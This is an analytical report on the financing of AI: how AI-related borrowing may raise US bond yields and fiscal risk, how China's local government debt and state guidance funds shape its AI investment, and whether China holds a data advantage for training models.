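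Private lending to data centres adds interest-rate risk to the bond market through interest-rate swaps. Private lenders usually want a floating rate, which follows the market, while data-centre owners have steady rents and prefer a fixed one. Suppose an owner borrows $1 billion at the floating rate plus 3%, and agrees with a bank to pay 4.5% fixed and receive the floating rate in return. The floating payments cancel out, and the owner pays 7.5% a year whatever happens to rates. The bank now receives fixed payments for years, much as if it had bought a long-term bond, and it will try to pass the risk on to other investors. De Vere and colleagues heard from market participants that such swaps may have added as much interest-rate risk as $50 billion or more of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025.

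The remaining channel is the displacement of bank bonds by technology companies' bonds. Financial firms issued about 38% of investment-grade bonds in 2025. They prefer floating-rate debt, so when they sell fixed-rate bonds they use swaps to receive fixed payments and pay floating ones, which takes interest-rate risk off the market. Technology companies generally keep their debt fixed. If $100 billion of their bonds displaces $100 billion of bank bonds, total corporate borrowing stays the same, but other investors have to carry the risk that the banks' swaps would have absorbed.

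De Vere and colleagues could not observe most of these swaps, so they looked for their effects in market prices. More long-term risk from any source should raise thirty-year yields relative to ten-year yields. The difference between thirty-year Treasury yields and thirty-year swap rates should indicate where the risk comes from. Treasury yields should rise relative to swap rates if the government sells more bonds, and fall relative to them if data-centre owners pay fixed rates through swaps.

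They then measured how strongly each difference moved with the term premium, using three common estimates of it. The difference between thirty-year and ten-year yields had become more sensitive to the term premium on all three. The difference between Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive on two and slightly more sensitive on the third. AI-related swaps would produce roughly this pattern.

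The evidence is suggestive at best. In 2025 American regulators eased a capital rule that had discouraged large banks from holding Treasuries. That change would also have lowered Treasury yields relative to swap rates. The estimate of an eighth is more reliable, but it covers only bonds and rests on forecasts from early 2026. Since then companies have borrowed faster and the Treasury has moved towards shorter debt, so the share is probably higher now.

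### Crowding out and reverse crowding out

In the usual account, government borrowing crowds out private investment. The CBO estimates that each dollar borrowed reduces private investment by 33 cents, so the $217 billion increase in the deficit in fiscal 2026 would eventually reduce it by about $72 billion.

AI companies seem to be cancelling very little. In August 2026 the Wall Street strategist Ed Yardeni argued that private borrowing is now raising the government's borrowing costs, an effect called reverse crowding out (Ma 2026, *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt*). American companies sold about $1.7 trillion of investment-grade bonds from January to July, 27% more than in the same months of 2025. Normally they would have had to offer much higher yields than the Treasury to sell so many. But demand for AI-related bonds was so strong that the extra yield barely rose, and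 Yardeni concludes that Treasury yields had to rise instead. Foreign private investors had also bought more American corporate bonds than Treasuries over the previous year, net of sales.

Bessent has described much of the corporate borrowing as "almost yield-agnostic", because the companies expect such high returns from AI that they hardly care what interest rate they pay. This is plausible for chips, which wear out so quickly that a higher interest rate adds little to their yearly cost. But Bessent has reason to prefer an explanation of high yields that doesn't put the federal deficit first.

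Yields also rose in 2026 because the war with Iran raised oil prices, a strong economy kept inflation up, and investors saw no plan to reduce the deficit. Yardeni's evidence is also consistent with investors having become warier of Treasuries and buying corporate bonds instead. That would keep the difference between the two yields small even if AI companies had borrowed nothing.

A rough calculation suggests that AI borrowing explains only a small part of the rise in yields. If corporate debt affects long-term rates as much as federal debt does, each 1% of GDP in borrowing adds about 0.03 percentage points. The $360 billion of ten-year equivalents is 1.1% of GDP and would raise yields by just over 0.03 points. De Vere and colleagues cite estimates that data centres will cost $3 trillion to $5 trillion over three to five years. If companies borrow a third of that, the debt would equal 3% to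 5% of GDP and raise yields by 0.1 to 0.15 points. By comparison, the ten-year yield in mid-October was 1.1 points above the CBO's forecast. The true effect could be larger, because the 0.03 estimate comes from decades in which debt grew gradually, and a sudden increase in bond issuance may move prices more.

S&P Global warned in July that hyperscalers were paying a higher premium over Treasuries than before, and that investors were becoming wary of these companies, once known for their strong cash flow. If the premium keeps growing, the companies will bear more of the cost of AI borrowing and the Treasury less.

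Interest rates have risen, but neither the US government nor the AI companies have cut their borrowing much, so other borrowers have to cut theirs. Rates on new American mortgages have passed 7%, according to The Korea Times. Higher rates also make power plants and transmission lines more expensive to build, which could slow the data centres that need their electricity.

### Whether growth will pay for the debt

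In 2025 the White House economic team expected an AI productivity boom to raise growth, lower inflation and reduce debt, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). Bessent was still making a similar case in September 2026, saying "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this," though he also called for spending restraint.

The earlier example, with debt at 100% of GDP and a primary deficit of 3%, is close enough to the real accounts to test this. The primary deficit was about 2.9% of GDP in fiscal 2026. Growth of 4% corresponds to the CBO's forecast of 1.8% a year plus about 2% inflation, and growth of 5% corresponds to Bessent's 3% plus the same inflation.

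| Case | Growth | Interest rate | Debt after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4% | 3.5% | 102.5% |
| Growth one point higher | 5% | 3.5% | 101.6% |
| Growth and interest both one point higher | 5% | 4.5% | 102.5% |
| Growth one point higher, interest 1.6 points higher | 5% | 5.1% | 103.1% |
| Growth one point lower | 3% | 3.5% | 103.5% |

Faster growth helps, but the debt ratio still rises. The gain disappears if interest rates rise as much as growth does, and they might rise by more. Under the method in CBO (2026), one extra point of productivity growth raises the natural rate of interest, the rate that balances saving and investment, by 2.45 points. In textbook growth models, that extra point eventually produces about 1.5 points of GDP growth, because companies add machines to match. One extra point of GDP growth would then come with a rise of about 1.6 points in interest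 rates, and the debt would grow faster than with no AI boom.

Only about a third of the debt comes due within a year, so in the first year the average interest rate would rise by roughly 0.5 points instead of 1.6, and debt would reach 102.1% of GDP. Higher tax revenue would also cut the primary deficit, by about 0.2% of GDP in the first year and by more in each later year if other spending stayed the same in dollars. But spending would rise too. Phillip Swagel, the CBO's director, has pointed out that faster growth raises wages, which in turn raise Social Security benefits.

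*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, lists five forces that could offset the gains from AI. People may live longer and collect pensions for more years, displaced workers may need income support, and income may shift from wages to profits, which the government taxes less. Interest rates may rise, and an AI arms race may raise defence spending. The paper still finds that the growth rate affects projected deficits far more than any other variable, so a large enough boom would lower them.

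Few published forecasts expect one that large. The CBO expects AI to add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, according to Lawder and Cowan. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 2.3% growth for the United States in both 2026 and 2027, and its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said in October that growth could not fix the budget fast enough. Benn Steil of the Council on Foreign Relations called steady 3% growth "highly unlikely" and cited an estimate that the country would need 3.3% just to keep the debt ratio stable, as Rowland (2026) reports in *IMF: US Can't Grow Its Way Out*. An opinion column in the Washington Examiner calculated that faster productivity growth would widen the deficit to 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2%, partly by raising interest rates.

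The AI build-out may so far be reducing tax revenue. The 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, so hyperscalers that spend more on servers can deduct more immediately. Corporate tax receipts were below the CBO's forecast in fiscal 2026, and these deductions are one likely reason. If the investment pays off, the government will collect the tax later. If it doesn't, past booms suggest that growth would slow. Aldasoro and colleagues found that GDP growth fell by more than one percentage point on average when earlier investment booms ended. Growth one point lower would take the debt in the example to 103.5% of GDP, even without the extra government spending that usually follows a slump.

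### Who holds the debt

Americans save too little to buy all the debt their government issues. The CBO expects households to save 5.1% of their income in 2026, and it told the Senate that a low saving rate makes the government depend more on foreign buyers. Economists at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, think this is why the United States could not carry as much debt as Japan, and they put the American limit at about 200% of GDP.

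Foreign investors own a little under a third of the US federal debt held outside the government's own accounts. China was once the largest of these investors. Its holdings peaked at about $1.32 trillion in November 2013, or 11% of that debt. By November 2025 they had fallen to about $683 billion, the lowest since 2008 and just over 2% of a much larger total. Japan and Britain each held more. The Treasury's data record where a bond is kept rather than who owns it, so China may hold more than they show, through custodians in countries such as Belgium.

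China could do less damage by selling its US federal debt than many people assume, because its recorded holdings equal about four months of the 2026 federal deficit. A sudden sale could still disrupt the market for days or weeks, but China would lose money by selling as prices fell, and the Federal Reserve could step in and buy.

The change in who buys Treasuries matters more. China's central bank bought them mainly to manage its currency and cared little about yield. Private investors now have to buy a larger share of each new issue, and they compare Treasury yields with what they could earn elsewhere, including on bonds that fund data centres.

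## China's local government debt and state AI funds

China's central government owes much less than Washington relative to its economy, and it pays much lower interest. Provinces, cities and counties, and the companies they created to borrow for them, owe most of the country's public debt. Local governments also supply much of the state money that goes into AI start-ups, so China's debts affect its AI effort mainly through the finances of its cities.

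### What China owes

Estimates of China's public debt at the end of 2025 range from about 69% to 127% of GDP, depending on which local debts they include. The lowest includes only debt that governments owe in their own names, which the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) puts at 41.2 trillion yuan for the central government and 54.8 trillion for local ones. By October 2026 this local debt had passed 61 trillion yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *财政部：前10个月全国发行新增地方政府债券45777亿元* (2026).

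The higher estimates add the debts of local government financing vehicles. For years cities could not borrow from banks or sell bonds themselves, so they set up companies, gave them land, and had the companies borrow instead. Beijing calls the part of this borrowing that local governments explicitly backed "hidden debt". In late 2024 it launched a 10 trillion yuan programme that lets local governments sell official bonds to pay off hidden debt. Caixin's *China Slashes Hidden Local Government Debt by Half in Two Years* (2026) reports a fall from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later. Much of that debt has become official debt. If a city sells 100 million yuan of bonds to repay a vehicle's loan, hidden debt falls by 100 million and official debt rises by the same amount, but the city gets a lower interest rate and more time to repay.

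| Count, end of 2025 | Trillion yuan | Share of GDP | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 41.2 | 29% | Central government debt only |
| Official total | 96.1 | 69% | Also official local government debt |
| Official total plus hidden debt | 102.5 | 73% | Also off-budget borrowing that local governments explicitly backed |
| IMF estimate | 177.5 | 127% | Official debt, all interest-bearing debt of financing vehicles with listed bonds, and outside money in state investment funds |

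The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) puts the debt of local government financing vehicles at 71.4 trillion yuan, or 51% of GDP. Chinese officials object that these companies' ordinary business debts are not government debt. The IMF replies that many of the companies do the government's work and earn too little to cover their costs. The official count fairly measures what governments legally owe, but the IMF's is a better guide to what they may end up paying, since the swap programme moved company debts onto government books. By 2025 Beijing had reclassified more than 71% of the roughly 18,000 vehicles on its list as ordinary companies. The IMF worries that some will keep borrowing for local governments under less supervision.

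### Cheap borrowing and tight budgets

The yield on ten-year Chinese government bonds was 1.8% in 2025, according to the IMF, about a third of the American yield in October 2026. Chinese households, companies and governments together save 42% of GDP, and capital controls keep most of that money in the country. State-controlled banks collect it as deposits and buy government bonds. In September 2026 government bonds made up 43% of all new financing in the economy, according to Sinification's *Economic Digest October 2026* (2026). In the first ten months of the year, local governments sold bonds with an average term of 15 years at an average interest rate of 2%.

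Heavy borrowing has therefore not raised Chinese interest rates as it may have done in the United States, but it has strained local budgets. Local governments paid 1.33 trillion yuan of interest from January to October 2026, or about 1.6 trillion at a yearly rate. The central government paid 0.82 trillion in 2025. Together that is about 1.7% of GDP, roughly half the American share. It exceeds the official defence budget of 1.78 trillion yuan, so China also fails Ferguson's test when local interest is included. It would pass on outside estimates of its military spending, which are higher. These totals exclude interest on the financing vehicles' debt. Each percentage point of that interest costs the vehicles about 714 billion yuan a year, nearly twice what the central government spends on science and technology.

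Local governments used to cover such costs by selling land to developers. Their income from land sales fell another 27.9% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *China's January-to-September fiscal revenue up 5.1% year on year* (The Business Times, 2026). They now repay old bonds largely by selling new ones, which covered 86% of the principal due from January to October. More than 60% of the 10.4 trillion yuan they raised by the end of November went to refinancing, according to *今年地方政府举债再次突破10万亿元* (陈, 2026).

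The IMF expects its broad measure of China's debt to reach 163% of GDP in 2034, but it rates the risk of a government debt crisis as moderate because domestic savings are large. National research funding has not suffered, as central spending on science and technology rose by 7.1% in 2025 while total budget spending rose by 1%. A shortage of money is more likely to limit what cities can do.

### Local debt and private companies

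The best evidence that local borrowing harms Chinese companies comes from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when Beijing announced a $590 billion stimulus and left local governments to raise much of the money. *Local Crowding Out in China* (Huang, Pagano and Panizza, 2016; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2020) found that local debt rose from 5.8% of GDP in 2006 to 22% in 2013.

No public source listed local government debt by city, so Huang and colleagues calculated it from the accounts of local financing vehicles. Before selling a bond, these vehicles must publish their accounts for at least the previous three years, including their bank loans. The resulting national totals were within 5% of the official ones for 2012 and 2013. Huang and colleagues then matched the debts of 261 cities, home to 91% of China's population, with the accounts of 387,781 manufacturing companies.

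They expected the damage to stay inside each city because Chinese credit was local. City banks rarely lent outside their own area, branches of the national banks answered partly to local officials, and rules capped interest rates and the amount each bank could lend. A bank that lent more to the city's financing vehicle had less for everyone else and couldn't attract more deposits by offering a higher rate, so it would refuse loans to private firms.

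In the city-level data, manufacturers' yearly investment averaged 8% of their assets, and a rise in local debt of 14 percentage points of GDP was associated with a 1.2-point fall in that share. Data on individual companies showed a smaller fall of 0.6 points. Private firms accounted for the effect, and the estimate for small firms was nearly three times the average. State-owned firms and large firms showed no significant change. *The Dark Side of the Chinese Fiscal Stimulus* (Huang, Pagano and Panizza, 2017) reports that foreign-owned manufacturers were also unaffected.

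Causation could run the other way, since a city may borrow more because private investment is collapsing. To address this, Huang and colleagues compared companies in the same city and year, which share the same local economy. They first compared them by location, and found that the link between debt and investment was about half as strong for companies near the border with another city. Distance to the neighbouring city's banks seemed to matter more than distance to the border, which suggests that debt affected investment through credit rather than land or labour. However, the data could not separate the effects of the two distances very precisely.

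They also compared industries that need a lot of outside finance, such as battery making, with industries that need little, such as paper making. Where local debt was 50% of GDP, the model's estimate of yearly investment in an industry like batteries is about 9% of assets, compared with an average of 10.5%. Investment in an industry like paper hardly changed. Private companies in indebted cities, unlike state-owned ones, invested more when they had cash, as one would expect of companies that can't get loans.

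### Whether AI companies feel the same squeeze

AI companies should be better protected than those manufacturers. Start-ups raise money mostly by selling shares, and Alibaba and Tencent have their own cash and access to bond markets. Banks also have political reasons to favour AI companies, much as they favoured state firms during the stimulus.

China also loosened its credit rules in 2015, dropping the rule that capped bank lending at 75% of deposits and formally removing the last interest-rate ceilings. Huang and colleagues found a stronger effect when they left bonds out of the debt measure, probably because bonds, unlike bank loans, are sold nationwide. The debt swap should therefore spread the burden beyond indebted cities by replacing financing vehicles' loans with bonds. But local debt is now several times larger relative to GDP than it was in 2013.

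Local debt probably does more harm to AI companies' customers. The "AI+" programme depends on factories and small businesses adopting the technology, and small private manufacturers lost credit after 2008. Governments are also customers. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts government purchases of AI in China at $5.6 billion a year. Local governments have fallen behind on their bills, and in 2025 they used some of their bond money to pay overdue debts to companies. A start-up that sells to a city may run out of cash before it is paid.

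### How a guidance fund works

Indebted local governments can still invest in AI through government guidance funds. The money comes from tax revenue, land sales and partners, often state-owned companies or state banks. Suppose a city puts in 600 million yuan and its partners add 400 million. The fund divides this billion among five smaller, professionally managed funds, and each fund's manager raises another 300 million elsewhere. The five funds then have 2.5 billion yuan to invest. A newspaper could accurately report the programme's size as 600 million, 1 billion or 2.5 billion yuan, which is one reason totals for guidance funds vary so much.

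The government agency that runs the guidance fund can veto investments that don't fit its plans, and it often has to invest locally. Managers of the smaller funds pick most of the individual companies. Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the money passed through such intermediate funds, so they traced it through up to four layers of ownership.

Losses are the hardest part of venture investing for a government to handle. A private investor might put 10 million yuan into each of ten start-ups, lose everything on eight, and still double its money if the other two return 100 million each. An official who approved the same ten investments has eight failures to explain and may face an investigation for losing state assets, but gets little reward for the two successes. Officials are therefore safer choosing older companies that already have sales. Many Chinese investment contracts, private as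 well as state, also require founders to buy back the investor's shares if the company hasn't listed on a stock exchange by a certain date, which makes the investment much more like a loan for the founder.

Officials also have a reason to invest too much. The management professor Zhou Li'an describes Chinese local government as a "promotion tournament" in which officials advance by producing economic growth. A fund can help them by attracting a promising company from another city. In March 2025 Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks.

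### What the funds have achieved

Beraja and colleagues estimate that guidance funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies by 2023, an average of about $19 million each. They define AI companies broadly, counting 1.4 million in China by searching business registrations for words such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Much of the money must therefore have gone to businesses far from frontier AI.

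Government funds reach poorer provinces that get almost no private venture capital, which is concentrated in rich coastal provinces. The government funds are spread roughly in line with where AI companies are. The companies they chose looked weaker at first, as privately backed companies had produced about three times as much software when they received their funding. Afterwards, software output grew faster at the government-backed companies, by around 500% by the end of 2023.

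That growth rate overstates the state funds' results, because fast percentage growth is easier from a low base. A company that goes from 2 programs to 12 has grown by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 has grown by 400% but added more than twice as many programs. Privately backed companies ended up with more software in total. Program counts are also a poor measure of quality.

Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both government and private investment, 71% got government money first. Private investors were especially likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly and the company had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think officials may know which companies suit coming policies. Private investors may also want a share in companies the state is going to protect, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

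Other evidence is less favourable to state funds. Caixin (2025) reports that they supply more than 80% of the capital in China's market for stakes in unlisted companies and are crowding out private investors. In a field experiment published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024, Colonnelli, Li and Liu asked Chinese fund managers to rate potential investors whose characteristics varied at random. The average private manager disliked investors with government ties, mostly for fear of political interference, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. State money may therefore attract private capital to weak companies and put off strong ones.

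The IMF estimates that Chinese industrial policy as a whole cost about 4% of GDP in 2023 and lowers GDP by about 2% by steering resources to less productive uses. Chinese officials consider the cost estimate too high because it relies on listed companies, which get more support than others. But the estimate leaves out subsidised investment through guidance funds, which would raise it. Nobody has shown whether the AI part of this spending pays for itself.

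### National funds and the new rules

Beijing has its own funds for the most expensive projects. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan for chip companies in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. In 2022 investigators detained several of its managers on suspicion of corruption. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, part of it from the Big Fund, so the two funds' totals overlap. The AI fund is smaller than what Alibaba alone spent on capital projects in three months of 2026.

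The State Council (2025) issued guidelines to correct local funds without closing them. They address cities' use of funds to poach companies, overcautious or incompetent managers, and officials who interfere in investment decisions. KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* reports that officials are to judge funds over longer periods and accept some losses, and that cities may no longer create a fund just to attract companies. Judging a fund by its whole portfolio would solve the problem of the eight failures, but only if auditors follow the same rule years later.

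In January 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and three other departments added rules on where government investment funds may invest, according to Yicai's *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds*. Funds should invest early, in small amounts and for the long term, and they may not buy listed shares or indirectly add to hidden debt. The agency also published a method for evaluating funds, which Sun and Liu (2026) cover in *New Vision for Govt Investment Fund Management*.

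In 2025 local governments put money from special-purpose bonds, which are official debt and normally pay for public works, into investment funds for the first time. The total was more than 80 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *Most of China's Local Bond Funds Go to Debt Repayment*. At the 2.08% average rate on such bonds in 2026, interest on 80 billion yuan is only about 1.7 billion yuan a year, but a city owes the full amount even if the start-ups fail. This ties state AI funding directly to local debt, so a city that has to cut its borrowing may also have to cut its fund.

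### Selling shares to the public

Stock market listings let funds sell their stakes and reinvest the money. Chinese AI companies began listing in large numbers at the end of 2025. Moore Threads, which designs AI chips, raised about 8 billion yuan in Shanghai that December, and its shares closed the first day at more than five times their issue price. Zhipu AI and its competitor MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised roughly $600 million each. Their combined proceeds were less than 2% of what Anthropic raised in its listing ten months later.

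Share prices in mainland China fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and on 2 November the authorities temporarily halted new listings. A long halt would hurt state funds in particular. Governments created an average of 238 local funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and venture funds usually last seven to ten years, so many now need to sell their holdings. Founders who promised to buy back shares if their company did not list by a certain date could also have to do so because of the halt, through no fault of the business.

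### Idle data centres and cheap compute

Local governments have put money into data centres as well as companies, and many of the first centres had too few customers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese business media, that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. That July, Reuters found that some centres were running at 20% to 30% of capacity and that more than 100 projects had been cancelled over 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. The cancellation figures are firmer evidence because they come from public records, while the 80% figure is a press estimate. Estimates of China's total capacity also vary too widely for anyone to calculate the unused share with much confidence.

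Xi Jinping has criticised the duplication. At a conference on cities in July 2025, he asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Local officials had reason to build anyway, because a data centre counts as investment in the year the city builds it, whether or not anyone uses it. In October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for judging officials partly on how they deal with problems they inherited, which would give them some reason to deal with unused data centres.

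American telecom companies went bankrupt around 2001 after laying far too much optical fibre, which internet companies later used at low cost. Defenders of the build-out argue that today's surplus will likewise become cheap compute, but AI chips last about five years, while fibre lasts for decades. Suppose a city spends 600 million yuan on servers that last five years and 400 million on a building and power connection that last twenty. If the data centre stands empty for two years, the servers lose 240 million yuan of their value and the rest loses 40 million, which together is 28% of the city's investment. The city still has most of the building's life left and a power connection that would take time to replace.

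Demand for the remaining capacity depends on its chips and location. Some early centres bought small numbers of several kinds of chip, which are of little use for training large models. Others are in remote western provinces, where cheap electricity suits training but distance makes them less suitable for services that have to answer users quickly. Demand has grown a great deal since 2025, and Nvidia servers in China have become so scarce that customers may want even older ones.

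If a city builds a computing centre and rents out its chips for less than they cost, its taxpayers are left with the debt while AI developers elsewhere in China benefit. China as a whole could still gain, but cities with falling land revenue can't subsidise compute this way for long.

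## Data as an input, and whether China has more of it

China has fewer AI chips than the United States and less money to buy them, so people who expect it to lead anyway often point to its data. It has more than a billion internet users, hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras and a government that can demand much of what companies collect. Whether this leads to better models depends on what kinds of data frontier developers need.

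### What developers train on

*The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how data needs change during training. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict text and takes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning teaches it to follow instructions, using millions of selected examples. Reinforcement learning teaches harder reasoning and needs millions of tasks with known solutions, or environments where the model can practise.

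| Kind of data | Main use | What limits the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Public text and code | General knowledge in pretraining | Developers already use most of the good text |
| Users' interactions | Finding out what people ask for and which answers fail; recommending products | Each company sees only its own users |
| Work by paid experts | Model answers and grading in fields such as law and medicine | Experts' pay and time |
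| Sensor and factory data | Robots, self-driving cars, product inspection, face recognition | Machines have to record it and owners have to share it |
| Data made by models | Fine-tuning examples, translations, worked solutions | The quality of the model that makes it |
| Training environments | Teaching agents to finish long tasks | Programmers' time and compute |

An environment for a programming agent might be a copy of a software project with a bug, plus a set of tests. The agent reads the files, changes the code and runs the tests, and training makes it more likely to repeat the steps that led to a pass. Once a company has built the environment, it can generate new attempts for as long as it can pay for the chips, and a large population does not help. As developers rely more on data they buy or generate, the advantage goes to companies with money, compute and strong models.

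### Shared data and diminishing returns

Any number of developers can train on copies of the same text, while a chip can do only one job at a time. Economists call goods like text non-rival. Chinese and American developers can both download Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, so it gives neither country a lead. Data gives an advantage only when secrecy, law or technical barriers keep others from using it.

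More data also helps less and less. Researchers often describe this with a power law:

error = c × D^-0.05

Here error is how far a model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones, D is the amount of data and c is a constant. The exponent is illustrative. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^-0.05, or 0.966, a cut of about 3.4%. Ten times the data cuts the error by 11%, and halving it would take about a million times the data (2^20). With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by 6.7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times the data.

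Small cuts in this error can still noticeably improve models. But training on more text takes more compute, so a country short of chips may be unable to use extra data. The formula also assumes that the new data resembles the old, whereas the first few thousand examples of an unfamiliar task can teach a model far more than another billion web pages.

### More people online

The claim that China has a data advantage starts from its number of internet users, about 1.1 billion by CSIS's count, compared with 316 million in the United States by ARI's. If every user supplied the same amount of useful data, China would have 3.5 times as much. If model error scales with data to the power of −0.05, Chinese models' error would then be about 6% lower.

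American companies, however, collect data from most of the world. Imbrie and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the most valuable American technology companies earned most of their revenue abroad, while Chinese ones earned nearly all of it at home. TikTok became the main exception, though an American-led joint venture has controlled its US users' data since January 2026. Much of the data on what users do online is also of little use for training language models. Records of purchases and taxi rides are excellent for predicting what somebody will buy next, which helps explain China's strength in e-commerce, but they don't help a model write software.

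Pretraining needs text, and little of the world's public text is in Chinese. English makes up more than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl and Chinese about 5%. People in China write much more than this suggests, but a lot of it is inside apps such as WeChat, which web crawlers can't read. Most Chinese AI developers don't have access to it either, because WeChat belongs to Tencent, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI own no large social network. China's big platforms also blocked links to one another for years, until regulators told them to stop in 2021.

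If four companies each hold a quarter of a country's data, pooling it would give each of them four times as much and cut its error by 6.7%. The loss from keeping the data separate is small if the four collections are alike, but much larger if each contains information the others lack, as with data from hospitals or factories.

ARI's argument about access is better. Many Chinese websites block foreign visitors or require a phone number linked to a Chinese identity document, while Chinese companies can read most of the American web. Chinese developers can therefore collect somewhat more text. If the closed sites added 10% to the text available, a model's error would fall by less than 0.5%, though the gain on questions about China or in Chinese would be larger.

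Chinese developers don't describe themselves as rich in data. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's corporate business, said in July 2026 that the world had nearly run out of usable training data (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). He said this was why the company had developed a training method that, by his account, gets twice as much out of the same data.

### Privacy rules and state access

Chinese companies are also less free to use personal data than the claim assumes. On paper, they face stricter rules than American companies. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires consent or another legal ground for using personal data, much as European law does, while the United States has no general federal privacy law. Chinese authorities do enforce the rules against large companies. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan (about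 $1.2 billion), mainly for illegal data collection.

ARI cites a counterexample, Zhenhua Data, a Shenzhen company that secretly compiled files on more than two million people around the world and received no known penalty. Cambridge Analytica, which harvested 87 million Facebook profiles for political campaigns, had to close. The comparison suggests that Beijing may tolerate the collection of foreigners' data, but it doesn't show that companies can do as they like with Chinese users' data.

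The Chinese state has much more freedom to collect data than Chinese companies do, and it sometimes shares what it collects. ARI cites a national database of genetic and medical records, built to speed up biomedical research. The best evidence that such access helps AI companies comes from face recognition. In a 2023 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared Chinese companies that won police contracts in places with many surveillance cameras to companies whose contracts gave them less video. The companies with more video went on to write more commercial software as well.

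That result probably doesn't carry over to frontier models, which learn little from street video, identity files or tax records. Imbrie and colleagues found that joining datasets across companies and levels of government remained difficult in China, and that the US military had a similar problem with data in separate systems and unusable formats.

Censorship reduces the data that Chinese developers can use. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, developers should sample each source and drop it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, categories that include political material. Dropping a forum for its political posts also removes its discussions of cooking and car repair. The loss is probably small for mathematics and code, and larger for history and current affairs.

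### Where the claim is strongest

China's strongest claim to a data advantage is in data that cannot be collected from the web. In 2024 it had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation and the United States had 393,700, according to CSIS. Developers of robots and other "embodied" AI need records of machines moving real objects, and few such records exist. Several Chinese cities have opened centres to produce these records, where workers guide robots through everyday tasks by remote control.

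In a new field like robotics, returns to data may fall more slowly. If error falls as a power of the amount of data, five times as much data cuts it by about 8% with an exponent of 0.05 and by 38% with an exponent of 0.3. But the number of robots overstates the useful data they provide, since a robot that makes the same weld all day adds almost nothing after the first week. The factory usually owns the records and may not want competitors to learn from them.

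China has a similar advantage in surveillance, with more than 700 million cameras by ARI's count, and in shopping and payments, where a single app may collect data on a customer throughout the day. The United States has strengths too. Its cloud companies hold large amounts of customers' business data, though they can't freely train on it, and Imbrie and colleagues judged that its military's sensors collect more data in more places than those of its rivals. The researchers concluded that neither country had a general advantage in data. That still looks right, although China's case is stronger now because of robotics.

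### Data policy in the two countries

In 2020 China's leaders added data to land, labour, capital and technology as a factor of production, or basic economic input. The government has since tried to get companies and agencies to trade it. Twenty measures issued in December 2022 separated the right to hold data from the rights to process it and to sell products made from it. A hospital, for example, could let a software company use its records while keeping the right to hold them. The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023, coordinates this work. Since January 2024 companies have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts, and some local government financing vehicles have used the rule to make their finances look stronger. A data market could give others access to data held by factories and hospitals, but companies still have little reason to sell to rivals.

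Both governments restrict data exports. According to ARI, China requires official approval before companies export data that could affect national security, the economy or public health. The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large collections of Americans' personal data. The rule applies to genomic data on more than 100 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. Direct sales above these thresholds are illegal, while suppliers and investors from the listed countries must meet security conditions. The rule protects privacy and may slow Chinese medical AI, but it doesn't cover public web pages, the main source of pretraining data.

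Copyright is a more obvious burden on American developers. ARI counted at least 47 American lawsuits over AI training data in 2025 and about five in China. American courts have partly sided with the developers. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Ross Intelligence, a legal search company, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by training a competing product on its case summaries. That June another judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Two days later a third judge found for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown harm to their sales, but he warned that other authors might succeed. Anthropic settled with the authors in its case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book (Fortune, 2026).

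Chinese courts have mostly dealt with what AI services produce. In two cases over images of Ultraman, a Japanese television hero, courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou held companies liable for letting users generate copies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require developers to respect intellectual property when training models, but few owners have sued over training. ARI argues that the Communist Party could make such cases disappear if they got in the way.

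Chinese developers are therefore less likely to face a payout like Anthropic's $1.5 billion, so books and journalism cost them less. The advantage is modest, because that sum is about 0.2% of what large American technology companies are spending in 2026, and American developers can buy or license the same books.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. A developer sends the teacher thousands of hard questions and trains the student to give similar answers. A worked solution from a good teacher is much more useful than an average web page, because every line bears on the task.

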